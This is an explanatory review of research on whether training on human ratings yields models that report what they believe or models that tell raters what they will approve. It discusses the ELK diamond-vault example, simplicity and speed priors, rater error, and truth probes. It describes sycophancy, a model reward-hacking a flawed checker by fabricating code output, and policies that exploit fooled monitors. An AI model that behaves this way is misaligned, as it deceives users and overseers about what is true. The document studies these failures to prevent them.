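# Being Correct and Seeming Correct: Which Policy Does Training on Human Ratings Find?

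## Two policies that can earn the same reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its answers. AI developers use it, alongside other methods, to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. The judges cannot always tell which answers are true, so they reward the ones that seem true to them. A model can therefore score well in at least two ways. It can report what it takes to be true, or it can give whatever answer the judges will accept. Both policies give the same answer on most easy questions, but they may differ on hard ones. Researchers disagree about which policy training is more likely to produce.

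### How training on ratings works

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks the basic method into three steps. First, developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. Second, they show human raters two or more of its answers, record which one each rater prefers, and use many of these preferences to train a reward model to predict what raters would prefer. Third, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers need the reward model because they can't pay people to read every answer generated during training.

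A common form of reward model, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each answer a score r and fits the scores so that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean even odds, and if A's score is 2 higher, raters pick A about 88 percent of the time. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true, so truth affects the scores only through the raters' choices, and only as far as they can recognize it. Lambert also points out that the preferred answer is often just the best of those offered, since a rater who compares two wrong answers still picks one. The finished model easily picks up raters' habits, such as favoring long answers or answers that agree with their own views.

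Gradient descent trains the model by changing its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps in whatever direction improves the score. If two quite different policies, or ways of answering, would score the same, the one the model learns depends on the inductive bias of the training process. This is the tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

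### Honest, true and approved

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three easily confused properties of an answer to a question about some quantity Y. The answer is truthful if it equals Y. It is honest if it is the value the model considers most probable, given what the model has observed. It matches the evaluator if it is the value the evaluator considers most probable.

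Suppose a bridge opened in 1932, a model's best guess is 1931, and the rater firmly believes 1935. An honest policy reports what the model takes to be true, so it says 1931 and loses the reward. A rater-pleasing policy says whatever raters will approve, so it says 1935, which is also wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truth coincide for a model that is capable enough and has enough information, because its best guesses are then always right. For other models, an honest answer can be wrong, so a test of accuracy does not measure honesty.

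Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test around the same distinction in *The MASK Benchmark*. They ask a model a factual question several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent reply as its belief. Then they put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement and compare what it says with that belief. Among 27 models from 2025 and earlier, those trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs but were no more honest by this measure.

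The method would not detect a policy that always gives raters the approved answer. Such a policy would give that answer to the neutral question too, and the benchmark would record it as the model's belief. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states more generally that researchers have no working definition of a model's honesty when they cannot tell what, if anything, the model assesses to be true.

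### The naive strategy and the diamond

Even if raters go wrong mainly on hard questions, training a model only on easy ones may not teach it to report what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) calls this a naive training strategy. Developers use only questions that people can answer with confidence, and hope that the model will keep reporting what it knows when the questions get harder. But the model could instead learn to predict what people would say, which works just as well on the easy questions.

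Their example is an automated vault that guards a diamond. The vault has too many sensors and moving parts for its owner to operate, so an AI system runs it. One part of that system, the predictor, uses the current camera view and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show afterwards. The owner picks plans whose predicted video looks good, but some plans produce good video even though the diamond is gone. In the version in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. To predict the resulting video correctly, the predictor must in some form represent the photograph, and the owner wants access to that information.

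So the developers add a reporter, a second output that draws on the predictor's internal state and answers questions in plain language. They train it on episodes in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, so that people can label every answer correctly. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would score perfectly on these episodes. The direct translator translates what the predictor represents into human terms. For instance, if the predictor represents what occupies each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it lies inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

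| What happens to the diamond | What the camera shows | Direct translator: "Is it still there?" | Human simulator: "Is it still there?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays on the pedestal | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it openly | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and covers the lens with a photograph | A diamond | No | Yes |

The two reporters give different answers only in the last row. As the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains, the human simulator works from the observations, so it must give the same answer for two worlds that look identical on camera. The training data contain no such case, because nobody could have labeled it correctly. If one were included by mistake, a fooled rater would mark "yes" as right and the human simulator would get the reward.

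Christiano and colleagues built this example as a worst case. They wanted a training strategy with no plausible way to fail, so they rejected a strategy if they could describe how it might fail. The example shows that both reporters fit the data, but it doesn't show how likely a real network is to learn each one.

### Three kinds of rater

Those odds depend heavily on the kind of mistakes raters make. Suppose a model has the right answer to each of 1,000 questions.

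If the raters make no errors, the honest policy and the rater-pleasing policy both match all 1,000 labels. They earn the same reward, so which one training finds depends on inductive bias.

Now suppose the raters mislabel 50 questions at random, as a tired person might by clicking the wrong button. The honest policy matches 950 labels. The policy that predicts what raters believe also matches 950, because it can't predict random slips and its best guess on every question is still the right answer. A large network could memorize the 50 wrong labels, but that wouldn't help it on new questions.

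Suppose instead that the 50 errors are systematic. Raters make them predictably, perhaps because all 50 questions touch on the same popular misconception. The honest policy still matches 950 labels, while the rater-pleasing policy matches all 1,000. More data of the same kind does not help. With a million questions, the honest policy would match 50,000 fewer labels than the rater-pleasing one.

Gradient descent does not have to fit every example, so a single predictable error may not determine which policy training finds. Astral Codex Ten's account comes close to treating one such error as decisive, since after one wrong label only the rule "say what the questioner thinks is true" fits every example. Christiano and colleagues are more careful, arguing in their appendix that training can tolerate a small amount of error if the inductive bias favors the honest reporter. If the honest reporter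 takes 10,000 examples to learn, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would do no harm. The error rate in the example above is 500 times 1 in 10,000. A model could also reach 1,000 by answering honestly on 950 questions and learning the misconception as a special exception, without predicting raters anywhere else.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about AI alignment, holds that human errors are systematic, calling them "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The forum dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* discusses his claim, and one participant asks why a reward that is slightly off in a known direction should be a disaster. The reply is that a reward that is slightly off everywhere would be fine, but human ratings may be nearly right on most questions and wildly wrong on others, and strong optimization finds the places where they are wrong.

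Hiring more raters helps only with random error. If nine raters each err independently one time in ten, their majority verdict is wrong about once in 1,100 questions. But if all nine share a misconception, the majority is wrong on every question it affects. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a bias shared by many raters can survive aggregation and enter the learned reward, though the numbers in its model are illustrative. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives conditions under which bias in human preferences makes a model agree with its users more after training than before.

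The cleanest experiments on the difference between the two kinds of error use computer programs in place of raters. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on decimal arithmetic, using a perfect checker to which they added chosen errors. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final result. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write Python-like code and make up its output. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, report that its accuracy fell from 85.6 percent to 0.6 percent. When the accepted word was "Certainly" instead, the model began its answers with that word but still did mostly sound arithmetic, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent.

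The dangerous errors are those that let wrong answers through. When Egashira and colleagues made the checker reject correct answers written in a certain format, the model learned to avoid that format and then caught up.

Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed 58 studies of this kind, conclude that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate. They add that random error can still do harm. One model trained with the rewards flipped on 40 percent of questions scored 72 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 76 percent with clean rewards, but another collapsed when 30 percent were flipped. They also say that errors tied to particular questions tend to erode accuracy slowly or stay bounded, because the model cannot cause them. The 50 misconceptions are errors of this milder type. A rater who falls for confident prose is a worse problem, since a model can write confident prose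 in answer to anything. Still, a magic word is far easier to discover than a working model of human judgment, and these experiments do not show whether training would find the latter.

### What the theorems leave open

Friedl and colleagues prove theorems about the cases of systematically mistaken and perfect raters. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every "robustly capable" agent is an evaluation simulator, their more general name for the human simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce the simulator.

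Both results depend on assumptions that real training does not meet. A robustly capable agent earns the highest possible reward under every change in its circumstances, so where reward follows the evaluator's mistakes, the agent must follow them too. Real models are not that capable. The result for perfect feedback also assumes that training does not favor any of these agents over the others, but gradient descent does favor some, and which ones it favors is the question in dispute.

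The forum post *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that the human simulator has learned to answer questions by reasoning much as a person would, instead of using what the predictor has worked out. On this account, it is not trying to look good, and it fails on questions beyond human ability because it lacks the means to answer them. The owner of the diamond is no better off, but the distinction changes what researchers should look for inside a model, since there may be no representation of the rater.

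Many machine-learning researchers expect training to find the honest policy when the labels are good, because "answer as well as you can" seems to them the more natural thing to learn. Christiano and colleagues grant that this is plausible on its face, since the predictor has already worked out what is going on and the reporter only has to put it into words. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* adds that a model predicting what people think must reason as they do and then take the extra step of attributing the result to them, so with perfect labels it would be more likely to drop that step.

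That argument supports less than it seems to, because a model that drops the step is trying to get the answer right but may still reason like a human and ignore the predictor. The post acknowledges that real labels will contain human biases, and that translating from a large predictor with alien concepts could be harder than reasoning from scratch. Optimists and pessimists mainly disagree about how hard the translation is compared with imitating human reasoning.

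Several kinds of evidence bear on which policy training finds. Some researchers argue from theory about which policy takes fewer bits to describe, which needs less computation, and whether pressure to give consistent answers favors the truth. These arguments are hard to check against real networks. Formal models of optimization derive the consequences of an assumed pattern of rater error, so their conclusions are only as reliable as that assumption. Experiments with human and AI judges measure which wrong answers the judges accept, and hence how much reward a model could earn through persuasion, but a model might never learn to do this. Training experiments test whether models do learn it, usually at small scale. Other researchers give models tasks that have no solution, where the honest reply is to admit failure, or train them on questions people can check and test them on questions people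 cannot. Released models provide the most realistic evidence, but it is also the hardest to interpret because each model has gone through many stages of training and outsiders rarely know which stage produced a given behavior.

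## Theoretical arguments about which policy is simpler

If raters make no mistakes, the honest policy and the rater-pleasing policy earn the same reward, and many researchers expect training to find whichever is simpler. They usually measure simplicity by description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that carries out a policy. A program that prints a million zeros is much shorter than one that prints the results of a million coin flips, which has to contain every result. A simplicity prior gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^−L, so each extra bit makes the program half as likely.

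Theorists have argued both that the honest policy is longer and that it is shorter. They disagree mainly about what a trained model already contains, and so about how much each policy would need to add to it.

### Why predicting the rater may take fewer bits

Paul Christiano argued in 2021 that the rater-pleasing policy is shorter. His example is a model that watches several days of video and answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. To do this well, it needs a world model, an internal account of how things are and how they change. People are part of the world, so a good world model can also predict what a rater will write in reply to a question.

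The rater-pleasing policy therefore needs only a short instruction on top of the world model to predict what the rater would write and output it. It can pass the question to the simulated rater as a string of characters, without interpreting it. The honest policy has to extract what will happen to Alice from the world model, which may store it in terms nothing like English. It must then translate those terms into words, whose meanings involve a lot of detail that does not compress.

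Christiano illustrated the argument with invented numbers. In his example, each policy consists of a world model and a head, the part that turns the model's contents into an answer. The world model takes a trillion bits, an honest head takes 10,000, and a human-predicting head takes 1,000. The honest policy is therefore 9,000 bits longer than the rater-pleasing one. That difference is less than a hundred-millionth of the total, but a strict simplicity prior still makes the rater-pleasing policy 2^9,000 times more probable.

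### Making the honest head pay for itself

The world model already describes people who know what words mean, so the honest head repeats information when it spells out those meanings. Christiano proposed that the model instead specify language first and then use it to describe people in fewer bits.

In his scheme the model has both heads, and a modified prior fills in its parameters in two stages. The first stage specifies the two heads and half of the world model, leaving out the facts about how people answer questions. This takes N/2 + 11,000 bits. The second stage fills in the other half, but is limited to versions in which the two heads agree on every question in a carefully labeled training set.

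That restriction saves bits, because it takes less information to pick one candidate from a shorter list. Each halving of the list saves one bit, so if only 1 candidate in 1,024 passes the test, the saving is 10 bits. Here the human-predicting head reports what the simulated people say, so the heads agree only if those people use words correctly. Christiano assumes that randomly filled-in people do so about as rarely as a randomly chosen honest head would be right, which is once in 2^10,000. The second stage then costs N/2 − 10,000 bits, and the total is

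(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000.

This equals the complexity of the rater-pleasing policy alone, so the saving offsets all the complexity that the honest head adds. The saving can't be larger than that, because a model could always make its heads agree by building a copy of one inside the other. It might be smaller if random world models tend to produce competent speakers, as a simulation of evolution might, because agreement would then be less rare and would rule out fewer candidates.

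To break the tie, Christiano added a second, more careful labeling process. In the ordinary process, a person answers the question alone. In the careful one, people also consult camera footage, other people's answers and AI assistants. The developers collect a small dataset that the ordinary process labels correctly, and a large one that adds some questions only the careful process gets right. The two heads have to agree on the small dataset, but the head that produces the model's output has to fit the large one. It can't do so by predicting the ordinary rater, who gets the added questions wrong. It could predict the careful process instead, but Christiano supposes that this takes 2,000 bits, because the process involves AI systems that are hard to simulate.

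| Output head | Other head | Cost of heads | Saved by agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Predicts ordinary rater | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |
| Honest | Predicts careful process | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| Honest | Honest | 10,000 | 0 | N + 10,000 |
| Predicts careful process | Honest | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| Predicts careful process | Predicts careful process | 2,000 | 0 | N + 2,000 |
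| Predicts careful process | Predicts ordinary rater | At least 2,000 | Under 1,000 (assumed) | Over N + 1,000 |

The combination that needs the fewest bits has an honest output head, but it would lose that lead if predicting the careful process took 1,000 bits instead of 2,000, or if agreement on the easy questions recovered only 9,000 of the honest head's 10,000 bits. Christiano himself called the assumptions somewhat heroic.

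### Two attacks on the repair

*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (Hubinger, 2021) states the argument precisely enough to check it for flaws. It compares two programs, M-plus and M-minus. Both build a world model from the input, deduce further statements from it and pass these to a final mapping. M-plus uses the mapping f-plus, which translates the question into the model's internal language, finds the answer there and translates it back into English. M-minus uses f-minus, which searches the deduced statements for one of the form "the human answers A to question Q" and outputs A.

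Write C(f | W) for the number of bits needed to specify a mapping f once the world model W is available. The two programs share everything else, so a plain simplicity prior treats them equally when

C(f-plus | W) ≈ C(f-minus | W).

Hubinger thinks this is very plausible. A world model that includes people must include a lot of information about language, which f-plus can reuse. Christiano's 10,000 bits would then shrink toward 1,000 without any special prior. But reuse could fail. A world model that simulates people neuron by neuron may contain no readable account of what words mean. If the world model does contain a readable account of how people get from facts to words, that account includes their mistakes, so an f-plus that copied it would behave like f-minus.

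For such cases the two-stage prior would still be needed, and Hubinger found serious problems with it. The first stage can impose any test on the second, not just the rule about agreeing heads, and doing so adds only the bits needed to state the test. A rater-pleasing model could use a test that splits every training video in two and requires the world model to predict the second part from the first. This test takes few bits to state, yet it rules out almost every world model except the right one. Most of the model's trillion bits therefore add very little to its complexity under this prior.

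An honest model can use the same test and also require its heads to agree. But a world model that predicts all the training videos probably already contains people who speak correctly. Requiring agreement then rules out few additional candidates, so it saves too few bits to offset those needed to specify the honest head. Hubinger calls this problem dataset conditioning, because the prior already contains information about the training data before learning starts.

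The natural repair is to apply the test to all possible inputs, not just those in the training set, but to exempt questions that the simulated person could not be expected to understand. The exemption is needed because people get some questions wrong, so the two heads should not agree on every input. In what Hubinger calls the "rocks for brains" problem, the simulated person understands nothing, so every question is exempt and the model passes the test even if its heads never agree.

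Such a person could not predict the training answers, so training would not select this exact model. But the honest head made up for its added complexity only because few candidates passed the test, and that saving is undermined if any world model with a sufficiently ignorant person passes. Hubinger considers dataset conditioning essentially fatal to the original scheme and the ignorant person essentially fatal to the repaired one. Requiring agreement only on basic facts might solve the problem, if someone can define those facts without referring to the simulated person.

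The attacks defeat one method of favoring honesty, but they do not show that ordinary training finds M-minus. Hubinger's view that reuse may produce a tie in simplicity suggests otherwise.

A reader's comment on the post points out that most questions have many true answers, and that choosing a useful one depends on what the person asking wants. Someone who asks how to design a chair, for example, does not want an arbitrary true statement about chairs. An honest head that handled such questions well might therefore need to model people, which would make the two policies less distinct. A reply proposes starting with closed questions and building judgments of usefulness on top of them.

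### Why simulating the rater may take more bits

In the Eliciting Latent Knowledge report, Christiano and colleagues began by assuming instead that the human simulator does not look up the rater's answer in the predictor. It therefore has to contain the rater's concepts, the relationships among them and a procedure for drawing conclusions. The direct translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept inside the predictor.

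If an honest translator is simpler than a simulator of a person, penalizing complexity should favor honesty. Developers could do this with weight decay, which pushes a network's parameters toward zero, or by stopping training early. They could also train a separate reporter for a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault. A translator would then need rules for only a few concepts, while a simulator would still need to model most of how a person thinks.

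The report's counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's length depends only on the human it imitates, but the translator's length also depends on the predictor. For example, the rule for counting the people in a room may be fairly short if the predictor represents solid objects. If it represents molecules, atoms or physical fields, the rule has to bridge more and more layers, and eventually becomes longer than a description of a human. Christiano and colleagues admit that the physics example is not very realistic. They worry more about messy mismatches, in which a model's internal concepts correspond to nothing that people would recognize.

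They also considered penalizing reporters that work with many different predictors. A direct translator is specific to one predictor, so it produces nonsense if the predictor's internal layout changes. A human simulator works with any predictor that represents the inputs and the video in the same way. But it could evade the penalty by memorizing its own predictor and giving nonsense answers when paired with any other. Memorizing the predictor takes extra bits only if the predictor itself takes many bits to describe. A predictor that tracks every atom under the same few laws is huge but has a short description, so both this penalty and the one on complexity could fail.

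In the bit-count example, the world model already contains a usable model of a person, and the added complexity comes from the translation. In the report, the simulator has to build the model of the person itself. A language model trained on human writing may already have both the model of a person and the translation, because predicting text rewards learning how people talk and what they talk about.

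*Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith's report on models that fake good behavior during training, gives a rough idea of how small the remaining difference could be. Carlsmith argues that what matters is how many extra bits a model needs to use a concept it already has. Even a model with 2^50 concepts could give each one a 50-bit label. If "what is the case" and "what the rater would say" are both among them, each head needs little more than a label, and the 9,000-bit gap mostly vanishes. Carlsmith doubts that real networks have anything like a database of concepts. The estimate also assumes that the model has a concept that covers its own best guess even where people would disagree, and the large-predictor counterexample casts doubt on that assumption.

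### Do real networks prefer short programs?

These bit counts matter only if gradient descent behaves something like a simplicity prior. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of this idea. It treats learning as compression, which means minimizing the sum of the bits needed to describe the model and the bits needed to correct its predictions on the training data. The number of correction bits grows with the number of examples, so a network should start with a simple, inaccurate rule and switch to a more complicated one when it has enough data for the better predictions to save more bits than the longer description adds.

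Marty and colleagues trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape determined the answer, but its color and a small watermark were also clues. The theory's predictions of how much data would make networks switch between clues correlated at 0.976 with the amounts at which they switched. In one set-up, networks relied on shape at intermediate amounts of data, then switched to the watermark with more data, because it was harder to learn but predicted the labels better. These predictions are not fully independent of training, because the theory's measure of a rule's complexity is how many examples a network needs to learn it.

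By the same accounting, rater error could outweigh an advantage in simplicity. Suppose the honest policy is 9,000 bits shorter, as the Eliciting Latent Knowledge report's first argument might suggest. With perfect labels, it keeps that advantage however many questions there are. But if raters are predictably wrong on 5 percent of yes-or-no questions, the honest policy needs about 0.29 extra bits per question to account for the labels, which cancels its advantage after about 31,000 questions. An honest policy with a short list of exceptions might still need fewer bits than a full simulation of the rater.

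Other experiments give less support to description length. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained language models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59 percent of the probability, where 50 percent would mean no preference. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the model mostly showed no preference.

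Krestnikov then lengthened the false rule by increasing the number of constants it used from 1 to 64. If networks penalized length, the correct solution's share should have risen, but it fell from 55.6 percent to 51.3 percent. Whether the model could predict the error did make a difference. In a model with 474 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 54.9 percent when the errors were random and 43.4 percent when a visible digit in the problem determined which error appeared. The lower figure may partly reflect lower confidence, and the correct solution still beat the particular wrong one used in training. The experiment involved no raters, but systematic rater error is predictable in the same sense.

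Mathematical results connect networks to short programs only under special conditions. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) studied networks that apply the same layer repeatedly (looped networks) and store their weights at fixed precision. Let K(f) be the length of the shortest program that computes a function f. Musat proves that the smallest total weight of a network computing f grows in proportion to K(f) / log₂ K(f). Weight decay would therefore favor short programs if training found the best possible solution, but the theorem does not establish whether gradient descent finds that solution.

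Training may also be more likely to find a policy that is common among randomly initialized networks, which could favor simple policies. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) discusses an experiment in which networks with random parameters computed simple functions far more often than complicated ones, with simplicity measured by a standard data-compression algorithm. Musat's analysis of random weights gives this argument less support. As looped networks grow, drawing weights independently at random produces either almost no networks with small weights or almost only networks that never output anything.

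*Solomonoff induction* also warns against treating such a bias as evidence of one universal simplicity prior, since every method of prediction favors whatever is short in some description language. Changing the language changes lengths by at most a constant. Theorists often ignore this constant, but it could easily exceed 9,000 bits, so which of the two policies is simpler may depend on the choice of language, which nobody has specified. Carlsmith prefers to measure simplicity by the number of parameters a network uses to implement a policy, because a policy that needs fewer parameters leaves more of them for other tasks that earn reward.

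RLHF starts from a pretrained model, not a random one. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining stores structure in the weights that makes complicated solutions easier to learn later. This could help both the honest policy and the rater-pleasing one. Even proof that training favors simple policies would not settle which policy answers new questions correctly. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that classical learning theory proves a link between simple classes of models and good generalization, but no such proof exists for simple individual models.

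### Is truth easy to read inside a language model?

If a language model already represents the truth of statements in an easily read form, an honest head might take very few bits to specify. Researchers look for such a form with linear probes, classifiers that compute a weighted sum of a network's internal activity. Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that a single direction in this activity separated true statements from false ones across several subjects.

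*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked how much of that success the wording of the statements could explain. Probes trained on statements comparing numbers were 97 percent accurate on statements about Spanish-English translation, compared with 49 percent for a classifier given only the words. But probes trained only on "larger than" statements did badly on "smaller than" statements, scoring 55 percent in a model with 70 billion parameters and 7 percent in one with 13 billion, where they got nearly every answer backwards.

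The choice of which layer to probe also matters. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes on early layers separated simple true and false statements almost perfectly, but reversed the two when the statements contained a negation. Probes on middle layers worked on both kinds of statement. A translator that read the wrong layer could therefore fit easy questions perfectly and fail when the phrasing changed.

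In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect truth in a model's activations. The probes transferred well among statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. However, they scored only about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, at spotting cases in which a model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise, which was the test closest to pleasing a rater. A probe trained on all these kinds of truth together did well on each of them, so a general truth direction exists, but probes trained only on ordinary truths did not capture it.

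This casts doubt on the hope that a model trained on checkable questions will learn the right translation, because the simplest rule that fits ordinary facts may fail when the truth differs from the listener's opinion. Further training appears to make the problem worse. In the pretrained version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on the other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on answers changed to please the user, but in the chat version they scored 0.62. Pushing a smaller model's activity along the general direction also slightly weakened its preference for correct answers, whereas most of the subject-specific directions strengthened it. The model may therefore contain a general signal for truth without using it to choose what to say.

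The successful probes may instead have found a representation of what informed people believe. Researchers can score a probe only on questions whose answers they know, and on those questions informed people usually believe the truth. A direction that represented informed opinion would therefore do just as well on such tests, and a head that used it would be a human simulator.

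## Theoretical arguments about which policy needs less computation

A program can be short and still take a long time to run. For example, a few lines of code can try a trillion lock combinations one by one. The arguments about description length therefore don't settle which policy needs less computation. Some researchers expect the honest policy to need less, because it can use what the model has already worked out about the world, whereas the rater-pleasing policy also has to work out what a person would think. If they are right, developers could promote honesty with a speed prior, an inductive bias toward policies that take little computation.

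### Three measures of speed

Researchers measure computation in several ways, which can differ on which of two programs needs less. Running time is the number of steps a program takes. Circuit size is the number of logic gates, such as AND and OR, in a circuit that computes the same answers. Circuit depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which determines how long the circuit takes if independent gates can work at the same time.

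Suppose the task is to take a 16-bit number, scramble it 1,000 times in the same fixed way and output the last bit of the result. Each round of scrambling takes 40 gates, and the longest path through them is five gates long. A learner could fit its training examples by following this rule or by using a lookup table. The table stores the training inputs whose answer was 1, and outputs 1 if the input matches one of them and 0 otherwise.

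| Policy | Running time | Circuit size | Circuit depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | At least 1,000 steps | 40,000 gates | Up to 5,000 |
| Lookup table, 1,000 examples | About 16 steps | About 8,000 gates | 14 |
| Lookup table, 10,000 examples | About 16 steps | About 80,000 gates | 18 |

These figures assume that half the answers are 1 and that a program finds an entry by branching on one bit at a time. The lookup table runs faster and has less depth than the rule, but only the rule gives useful answers to new inputs. The table's circuit is smaller than the rule's with 1,000 examples but larger with 10,000, because the table's size grows in proportion to the number of examples. A simplicity prior would favor the rule, since a loop takes few bits to write however often it repeats.

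Anyone who measures computation by running time must also choose between counting the longest run and the average run. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, a forum post on using speed priors against deceptive AI, argues for the average. If only the longest run counts, a policy can do unnecessary work on every easier question without increasing its measured running time, as long as none of them takes longer than the hardest question.

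### Looking up the answer or reasoning like a person

In Eliciting Latent Knowledge, Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing the reporter for the computation it uses. They imagined that the predictor and the human each have a network of linked variables, such as where the diamond is and whether someone has touched the camera. Inference means using the known variables to work out likely values for the rest. The predictor has already done this in its own network before anyone asks about the diamond. The direct translator can read off the relevant values, while the human simulator must do inference in the human's network, even to answer one simple question.

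As with description length, this advantage can disappear if the predictor is very large. Suppose the predictor has 10^13 variables and the translator has to check one in a thousand of them to find the diamond, which takes 10 billion operations. If simulating a person's reasoning takes 1 billion, the human simulator needs a tenth as much computation.

The translator could still need less computation than the simulator if human inference is hard. Nobody can do perfect inference about the real world, since that would include recovering the message in any encrypted text. A simulator with limited computation must therefore approximate, and it gets more accurate the more it computes. The translator can reuse all the inference the predictor has done, and this benefit may grow as predictors get larger.

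Hard inference favors the translator only if it affects the reward. Raters label questions they can answer with confidence, so the training set may contain few that are hard for a simulated person. The simulator then gets full reward with a fixed amount of computation, and translation takes more than that if the predictor is large enough. Adding encrypted messages would not help if neither the simulator nor the translator can handle them. Developers would need questions that are hard for the simulator but not for the translator, and switching to translation would have to save more computation time than any shortcut within the simulation.

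Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a dataset like this, but they considered the counterexample much less damaging than their earlier ones. The dataset would be difficult to label, because real raters are likely to get questions wrong if they are hard for a simulated person. If those errors are systematic, they reward the simulator.

### Charging the reporter for what it reads

Christiano and colleagues also considered penalizing the reporter for the total computation that goes into every predictor variable it reads. The predictor computes what happens in the vault before it produces the video, so the video is the furthest "downstream" of its variables. The human simulator needs the video, while the direct translator can use the earlier variables that represent events in the vault. Developers would also have to penalize the reporter's own computation, because otherwise it could read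 only the inputs and repeat the predictor's computation without penalty.

For instance, suppose a robber steals the diamond and hides the theft behind a fake screen that later rips. The direct translator can answer that the diamond is gone once the predictor has inferred the theft, while the human simulator can answer only after the predictor has inferred whether the camera will show the rip.

A more careful robber defeats the penalty. This robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the predictor has predicted the tampering, a reporter can conclude that a person will believe the diamond is safe, but can't yet tell whether the robber will take it. A reporter could save time by answering "yes" as soon as it finds either that the diamond will stay or that the person will believe it stayed. This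 shortcut gives the wrong answer if the theft goes ahead. Training could still favor it if it ever saved time on a training question, because the person's belief and the truth agree on those questions.

### What the prize contest added

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center held a contest for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. The center gave prizes to proposals that its existing counterexamples did not rule out, but then described a new way each family of winning proposals could fail.

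Several winners proposed other penalties or limits on how much of the predictor a reporter reads. If the reporter can choose what to read, the careful robber is still a problem, because determining what a person will believe may take fewer variables than determining what is true. One variant trains another model to reconstruct the video from what the reporter has read, and penalizes the reporter if the reconstruction succeeds. This fails because a reporter may likewise be able to tell what a person will believe without reading enough to reconstruct the video.

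Developers could instead choose a small set of variables in advance for each question. However, a predictor might keep a list of facts in whatever order it inferred them, so developers could not know where it would record the diamond's position. Developers could also train many reporters on random parts of the predictor, hoping that some parts allow translation but not simulation. If simulation needs far fewer variables, almost every part that allows translation will also allow simulation.

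Another winning idea was to compress the predictor's state, keeping enough to answer many questions but not enough to reconstruct the video. The most efficient compression might simulate a person, because it could then discard everything that means nothing to people. Such a compression would also copy the person's mistakes. The Alignment Research Center was unsure whether a real network could compute it, since the most direct method lists every possible world. It expected the best practical compressor to translate in some places and imitate people in others.

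One proposal was meant to make honesty save computation for the predictor. The reporter describes the situation in human terms to a second AI that reasons in those terms, and the predictor uses the result. Simulating a person first would save no computation, because the predictor would already have done the person's reasoning. But an honest description may not be the best way to get useful work out of the second AI. The reporter could instead describe an imaginary room with a computer running whatever calculation the predictor needs, so that the second AI does that calculation.

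A penalty that fails the center's worst-case test might still make honesty more likely in an ordinary network.

### Hubinger's case for and against speed priors

Evan Hubinger gave arguments on both sides in 2022 and was more skeptical than Christiano and colleagues. One argument in favor is that the human brain has a lot of memory but performs few sequential steps per second, so it must rely on fast methods, yet it handles new problems well. An argument against is that the laws of quantum mechanics are short to write down but very slow to simulate.

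Hubinger worries most that speed priors favor shortcuts that fail on new cases. His example is a model of balls bouncing in a box. With 100 balls, checking every pair for a collision takes 4,950 comparisons. If the balls collide only with near neighbors during training, checking only those is faster, but the model fails once the balls mix. More varied training data would rule out this shortcut. But a commenter on *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* points out that when developers reject lookup tables for failing a test, a speed prior will favor similar tables with just enough extra entries to pass.

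Hubinger argued that a strong enough penalty on running time or depth selects a lookup table, so developers would have to penalize description length as well. This brings back the problem from the arguments about bits, since if an honest reporter takes many more bits to describe, that penalty may outweigh its advantage in speed. Developers would also have to choose how much weight to give each penalty, and they could know that some weighting favors honesty without knowing which one. Penalizing circuit size avoids this choice because every extra gate also makes the circuit longer to describe, but nobody has shown that the resulting balance favors honesty.

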